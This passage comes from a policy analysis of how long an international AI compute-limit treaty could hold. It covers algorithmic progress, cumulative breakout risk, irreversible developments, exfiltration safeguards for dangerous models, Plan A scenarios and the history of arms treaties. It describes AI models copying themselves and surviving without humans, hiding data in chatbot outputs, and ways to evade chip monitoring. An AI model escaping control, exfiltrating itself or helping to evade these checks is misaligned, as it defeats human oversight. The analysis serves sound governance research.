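| 2.23 times, from extrapolating the small-scale experiments | 11 | 16 |
| 3 times | 8 | 12 |
| 10 times | 4 | 6 |
| 60 times | 2 | 3 |

The 10²⁷ figure is invented, since nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. If the true figure is a tenth of that, every entry in the 3-times row falls by about two years. The assumed rate of progress matters much more. Research restrictions that cut progress from 3 times a year to 1.5 times would add thirteen years to the eight-year estimate.

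The example leaves out better chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the figure at 1.5. Better chips don't raise the legal limit on an unregistered cluster's computing power, because the draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents. But a cheat with a fixed budget benefits from both better chips and better algorithms. If each improves 1.5-fold a year, that cheat closes a 5,000-fold gap in about ten and a half years, instead of 21 with better algorithms alone.

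A cheater could also link many small sites. MIRI estimates that together these could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware. The hidden project that Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine, with 500,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 58 days without any progress. The years in the table are therefore an upper limit on how long governments could ignore small clusters, and enforcement could fail much earlier for other reasons.

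Governments could respond by lowering the limit on unregistered clusters. Lowering it from sixteen chips to four would gain them about fifteen months if progress is threefold a year, but they would have to inspect many more people.

### Small risks over many years

Even a low yearly risk becomes serious if enforcement has to last for decades. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody completes a forbidden project undetected, the chance of this happening at least once in twenty years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 1% a year, it is 18%. To keep the twenty-year risk below 10%, enforcers would need to hold the yearly risk to about 0.5%.

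Assuming a constant risk is also too optimistic, because cheating gets easier as algorithms improve. If the risk starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point every year, the chance of a breakout is 43% within ten years and 90% within twenty.

The time available to respond can shrink too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development together, one six months behind the other. If the country behind secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need twelve months to catch up, because it learns mostly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so if the follower resumed after a year it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, though the visible gap between them wouldn't have changed.

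With less time to respond, the leader needs more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last about 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. A rival with more computing power of its own leaves the leader even less time to respond.

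Gan chose the costs and payoffs as illustrations, so the results are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. They are more convincing on what lengthens or shortens an agreement than on the dates. Cheap monitoring prolongs the agreement a great deal, and an aligned AI could plausibly make monitoring much cheaper. Stockpiling chips during a pause shortens the agreement. When compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement in the main example ends after 11 months.

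### What governments could not undo

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He starts from the rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The fifteen developments fall into four groups.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
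|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | Existing chips that nobody can trace; new chip production that nobody can track | Ways to fool chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new and far more efficient kinds of AI | Training across many sites; failed research restrictions | – |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | – | – |
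| Politics | – | Society's dependence on AI; shifts in world power | Lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern is plausible. A government can admit inspectors it refused a year earlier, but an algorithm can't be made secret again once it is widely known. Political obstacles most often stop people from trying to limit AI, yet many of them are easier to fix than the technical damage that builds up during the delay.

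Barnett also warns that governments may not notice when it becomes too late. Nobody knows how many untraced chips are too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. The paper therefore recommends starting now with precautions that impose little burden. For example, chip companies could rent computing power to small customers instead of selling them chips, which would keep the hardware at a few large sites without stopping anyone from using it.

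### Policing a model that already exists

Training a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, even if its owner never releases it. Until somebody trains one, inspectors can concentrate on training, which may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas running the finished model may take only a few.

The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a dangerous model of that size would fit on a cluster that nobody has to register. The registration threshold would for years keep such a cluster from training a dangerous model, but it would not stop the cluster from running a stolen one.

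The owner could offer to delete the model but cannot prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves many versions. A developer could also secretly copy the model from its own hardware far more easily than an outside thief could.

So governments would also have to police how AI models are used. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or improving AI, or check that every chip runs only approved models. Either way, they would have to inspect even small clusters. If the dangerous model can do AI research, its owner could also use it to find better algorithms without another large training run, which would erode the limit faster.

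The problem is worse if the model can copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including shutting down the internet's infrastructure and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere. Even these measures might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it to cause a catastrophe. An aligned AI able to help police the world would very likely meet that definition. Governments that rely on it would therefore have to guard every copy from the start, and they could no longer choose the easier policy of never training such a model.

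*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how the guarding might work. Staff search everyone who enters or leaves a data centre for memory sticks, and the network connection is so slow that copying a model out would take decades. For a one-terabyte model and a period of twenty years, the whole site could send only about 13 kilobits per second, or some 260 words of plain text a second. That would be enough for a research team's reports, but a site that ran a public chatbot would have to send far more, and inspectors would have to check that its answers carried no hidden data.

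### What the time is for

A delay is worthwhile only if people use it well. The scenario's plan, called Plan A, lets AI advance slowly under American and Chinese supervision until the mid-2030s. The two countries then pause development once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and have those AIs work on alignment until around 2040.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, argues that the length of the delay matters less than the research done during it. Alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed, and capable AIs could do much of that quickly. Research on today's systems may also be useless for the next kind of AI. Countries that aren't racing can use safer methods that are less computationally efficient, such as models that write out their reasoning in plain language.

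The author guesses that a well-run ten-year slowdown, the author's own plan, has a 95% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50% for ten years under a crude cap on compute and 20% for no slowdown. The draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to the crude cap, because alignment researchers would mostly have to work with existing models. Its drafters expect alignment to be hard and would rather have the option of waiting for decades.

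The time could also be used to build stronger defences, so that the world could survive some breakouts that would be fatal today. Governments could use it to bring more countries into the agreement too. In the scenario, other countries accept the rules in return for access to the permitted AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

But a delay that collapses can leave the world worse off. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A holds back software while the world's compute grows about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year without the plan might take two weeks in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

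As a safeguard, each country in the scenario builds its data centres within the other's reach, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. If one side cheats, the other destroys the cheater's data centres. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the attack, because it would lose its own data centres too, and probably much of its economy. It suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a single false alarm could then start a war.

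Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of halting chip production and letting software advance slowly. Governments can always add chips later, but they would hate to destroy chips they had already paid for. However, software advances can leak. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that hidden projects could use 38% of all progress if research were public, and still 7% under strict secrecy. A lasting treaty would probably have to restrain both chips and software, because the training limit would become less effective over time if only chips were frozen, and a collapse of the treaty would be more dangerous if only software were.

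### How long treaties last

The agreement may fail for political reasons before technology undermines it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. It puts the risk of a hidden project overtaking the agreement, or forcing its members to act, at about 20%. If the two risks were independent, the agreement would have about a 40% chance of avoiding both for ten years.

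Earlier treaties give a rough idea of whether that is too gloomy.

| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice that it would leave |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, then New START | 1994–2009, 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired |
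| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Still in force, though North Korea left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Still in force, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Since 1989 | Still in force, with nearly every country taking part |

The agreements that ended were all between a few rivals, and a change of leadership could be enough to end one. Each of the three American withdrawals came under a later president than the one who made the agreement. A US-Chinese limit on AI training would share that weakness, and a ten-year delay would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

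The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Companies found substitutes for the chemicals it banned, and members restricted trade with countries outside it, so staying in was usually cheaper than leaving. No country expected to gain global dominance by making refrigerants. As the Biological Weapons Convention shows, a treaty without inspections can last a long time while a member breaks it, so a treaty's age is not good evidence that members comply.

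The protocol also had a good way to update its limits. If its members can't agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member. The Washington treaty was less flexible. It capped the total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers, so navies built large cruisers instead, and the main naval powers didn't agree to cap those until 1930.

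An AI treaty would face that problem every year as algorithms improved. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could block a lower threshold, because the Council needs consensus. A safer rule would lower the threshold on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to keep it unchanged.

The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow each lasted about fifteen years or more. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of three each year, sixteen would be enough to train the example's dangerous model after eight years. Both governments could therefore still be obeying a training treaty years after it had stopped protecting anyone.

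### Whether aligned AI could keep up

The progress that weakens the limit also makes the inspectors' AI cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the price of running openly available models, at a fixed level of ability, by a factor of about 3.2 a year (90% range 1.5 to 6.8). This rate is close to the lower estimates of how fast training gets cheaper. If both rates held, each year enforcers could read about three times as many records for the same money, while the smallest cluster they had to worry about would shrink to a third of its size.

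Much of enforcement wouldn't get cheaper in this way, because inspectors would still have to travel and judges would still have to approve searches. Extra intelligence also doesn't help much if a forbidden training run looks exactly like someone playing video games.

An aligned AI could do more by slowing the erosion itself. As AI does more of the world's AI research, a model that refuses to work on forbidden algorithms increasingly restricts that research, though only for people who have no other capable model. Governments could also have their AI look for better algorithms inside a sealed laboratory, to learn how far they should lower the limit before anyone else discovers the same methods, but a leak could quickly undo years of enforcement.

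On these numbers, aligned AI has a reasonable chance of keeping up while dangerous training takes hundreds of chips, especially if research restrictions keep progress well below threefold a year. It would probably fail once a few gaming cards were enough, unless governments accepted surveillance of nearly everyone. In a footnote, Forethought raises the possibility that aligned AI could enforce a ban on dangerous software indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't count on enforcement lasting that long. According to *Introducing Plan A*, they would use the delay to build AIs that people can fully trust, then give those AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, while elected and other human leaders kept making everyday policy.
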